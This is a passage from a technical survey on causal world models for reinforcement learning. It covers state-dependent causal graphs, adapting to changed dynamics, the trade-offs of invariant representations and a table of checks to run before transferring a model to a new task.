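Small errors in a causal graph can make a large difference to an abstraction built from it, because a single false arrow can bring in a variable together with all its ancestors. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared a dynamics model that outputs the next state with one that scores candidate next states. The second handles abrupt contacts better. On the block tasks, its graph was 90.5 per cent accurate, against 87.5 per cent for the first model. But its abstraction for picking up a block classified 95.7 per cent of the variables correctly, against 53.2 per cent, even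 though both models were given the true causes of the reward.

### Dependencies that change with the state

A single graph has to include every dependency that ever occurs, so for many robots it can leave out few. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined the exact derivatives of eight simulated control tasks along the paths of trained agents. In four tasks, every current state variable affected every next state variable at some point. In the other four, between 5 and 19 per cent of the possible dependencies never appeared. Many dependencies were still absent most of the time. In a task where a finger turns an object, some were absent in 85 per cent of the steps, mainly because the finger was not touching the object.

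Hwang, Kwak and colleagues therefore learn several graphs in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An encoder maps each state and action to a point and assigns it to the nearest of $K$ learned prototypes. Each prototype has its own graph, which determines which inputs the predictor may use. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the number of arrows, so it favours groupings that remove arrows. Grouping states by whether a door is closed can remove arrows between rooms, while grouping them by whether the lights are on removes none.

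The paper proves that, for any fixed division into groups, the graphs with the best score are the true ones if the penalty is small enough, data is unlimited and assumptions like those of CDL hold. Finding the best division is much harder, and the practical algorithm has to approximate it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, add active experiments to this approach. Their agent seeks states where its estimate of the causal graph is uncertain, then sets variables to new values to test the graph's arrows. On unseen states in one version of a chemical simulator, its accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 58 for the method of Hwang and colleagues and 36 for CDL. The advantage over CDL is clear, but the 5-point lead over Hwang and colleagues' method is small relative to the standard deviations of the two results (14 and 10 points), so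 the benefit of the experiments is uncertain.

State-dependent graphs add a risk for transfer, because a model may use the wrong graph in an unfamiliar state. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested an earlier model that chooses one parent for each variable according to the current state. Its accuracy fell from 88 per cent on familiar states to 36 per cent on unseen ones, while CDL stayed at 97 per cent. That model is an extreme case because it allows only one parent per variable, but a method with several graphs should still fall back on the single graph when a state is far from all its prototypes.

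### New dynamics

None of these abstractions helps if the new task changes the target's own mechanism. Suppose the sled moves to a rough track, where $V' = 0.5F + h$. With pushes of variance 1, the error of the old rule $\hat V' = F$ rises from 1.00 to 1.25. The increase is small because the wind accounts for most of the error, but a planner that aims for a velocity of 2 will reach only 1 on average.

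Correcting this requires estimating the push's new coefficient from new data, because the coefficient was 1 in all the old data.

Knowing the causes still greatly reduces the data needed. When the push is the only input that affects the velocity and the wind remains unobserved, ordinary regression on $p$ independent Gaussian inputs has an expected excess error of $p/(n-p-1)$ on the rough track after $n$ random pushes. Regression on the push alone has an excess error of 0.04 after 30 pushes. Adding 19 irrelevant inputs raises it to 2.2, far above the 0.25 from leaving the old rule uncorrected.

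Methods that adapt within a learned family of changes, such as CoDA, may need even less data, but only if the new change belongs to that family. *SPARTAN* (2024), a world model that learns state-dependent graphs, adapts by searching a space of interventions it learned in training. If a ball starts to teleport, for example, that space may contain no intervention that fits, whereas fine-tuning the whole model would work with enough data.

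The average error is a poor way to detect a changed mechanism. With 100 pushes on the rough track, its increase from 1.00 to 1.25 is less than two standard errors. Regressing the old rule's errors on the push gives a slope of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, which is five standard errors from zero.

### The price of invariance

Even when nothing important has changed, an invariant model may be worse than an ordinary one, because it has discarded useful features. On the sled, the best rule that uses the flag has an error of $1/(c^2+1)$, so leaving the flag out costs

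$$1 - \frac{1}{c^2+1} = \frac{c^2}{c^2+1}.$$

This is 0.5 for the first training flag and the reversed flag, and 0.8 for the second training flag. Dropping the flag is worthwhile only because its correct weight in the new task is unknown.

On a new sled, the pooled rule $F + \tfrac37 G$ has an error of 0.51 if $c = 1$ and 2.22 if the flag is reversed ($c = -1$). Its expected error is lower than that of $F$ alone, which leaves the flag out, as long as the chance of a reversed flag is less than 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

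With labelled data from the new task, one can correct the invariant rule by regressing its errors on the flag reading, which requires only one new coefficient. For $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, the expected error after $n$ pushes is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-2}\right).$$

This error equals that of $F$ alone after three pushes and is lower from the fourth onwards. After 20 pushes it is 0.53, close to the best possible 0.50. With many discarded features, the correction would need more data or a penalty that keeps the new weights small. It can also go wrong if the flag's meaning changes again during the task, so the regression should continue as new data arrive.

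The correction is possible only if the encoder still records the flag; otherwise, the representation has to grow. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allows the hidden state to gain dimensions with each task. The agent first tries varied behaviours that should reveal hidden factors, such as lifting cubes of different weights. The method then fine-tunes the old encoder with the extra dimensions and learns a mask that selects those needed to predict the new reward, with a penalty on the mask's size. The policy uses only the selected dimensions.

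Fine-tuning the encoder restores missing variables without retraining everything from scratch. It can also alter the old features, so a transition model that relies on them needs to be rechecked on the earlier tasks.

### Checking the conditions beforehand

Without data from the new task, the best available test is to hold out each training environment in turn, but this covers only the kinds of change that occurred in training. In the original sled environments, a rule fitted with the first flag has an error of 0.25 with the second, and a rule fitted with the second has an error of 0.52 with the first. Both errors are lower than the error from using $F$ alone, so someone relying on this test would use the flag, with no warning that it could be reversed in the new task.

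A short trial in the new task is more informative, especially if some of the actions are random. A trial that repeats familiar actions could miss a change that appears only with harder pushes. The tests work best in the order shown in the table, because an error in the encoded state can make an unchanged mechanism look different.

| Condition | Data from the new task | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder reads the new observations correctly | observations with a few directly measured states | compare the encoded states with the measurements |
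| Training covered the relevant states and actions | a trial run towards the new goal | measure the distance from each state–action pair to the nearest training pairs |
| The abstraction keeps what the reward depends on | observations with rewards | check whether the full observation predicts the reward better than the abstract state does |
| The mechanisms have not changed | transitions after random actions | regress the model's errors on the inputs it uses |
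| The discarded features would not help | the same transitions | regress the model's errors on the discarded features |
| Errors stay small over the planning horizon | several complete episodes | compare predicted and actual total rewards |
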